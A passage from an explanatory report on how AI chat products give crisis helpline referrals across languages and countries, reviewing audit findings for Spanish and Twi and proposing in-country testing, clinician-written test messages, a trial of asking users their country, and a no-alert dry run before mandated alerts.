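Only 11.3% of the Spanish citations led to sites in Spanish-speaking countries. Many of the others led to Spanish pages on American government sites, which may list services that someone in Mexico can't use. But all the testers were in the United States, and the products could detect that. An American page in Spanish may have been the right answer for someone who seemed to be a Spanish speaker in America, so the audit can't show whether the products ignored the user's location or used it correctly.

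For Twi, 37.6% of citations seemed to be in the right language or from the right country, but Nguyen and colleagues judged this from the web addresses. They didn't check that the links worked or that the services answered, both of which a person in Accra needs.

None of these three studies included Urdu, Punjabi, Chichewa or Tumbuka. They also used separate posts or questions, each in a single language, while many people in Lahore mix Urdu with English or type Urdu in Latin letters.

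### Testing from inside each country

To separate the effects of location and language, testers would have to vary one and hold the other constant. They could send the same Spanish messages from Mexico City, Madrid and New York, and the same Punjabi messages from Lahore and Montreal. If the helpline changed with the city and still suited the language, the product would be using both correctly. Testers should repeat some messages with a VPN, a foreign SIM card and an account from another country, and do the same in apps built on the model.

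They would also have to check each number against a verified directory, because a product can identify the country correctly and still give a number that no longer works. About 460 tests in a country would measure a 95% success rate to within two percentage points. Software could run most of these tests after each new release, as long as it connected from inside the country.

Local clinicians and people who have been suicidal should write the test messages in each language. Each set should include harmless messages as well as dangerous ones, because a test with only dangerous messages would not reveal a product that flags everything. The same clinicians could then judge whether the model noticed the danger, asked a sensible question and suggested help that exists nearby. A developer could publish the results in its system card, the test report that comes with a new model, and show each language's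 rate of missed cases beside the rate for English.

A trial could settle whether the system should ask users which country they are in before giving them a crisis line number. Half the users who need a crisis line would see a number for their likely country and be asked whether it is right, and the other half would be asked about their country first. Researchers would compare how many in each group received a number that works where they are, and how many left before getting one. If fewer than 4% left because of the question, asking first might be worth the delay in countries where the system is poor at detecting location.

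Before a provider alerts anyone under a national law, it should know how many alerts would go to families of people who live in other countries. It could run the system for a month without sending alerts and ask a sample of the users it would have reported which country they were in. If one in a hundred were in another country, a provider sending 10,000 alerts a year would wrongly contact about 100 families.
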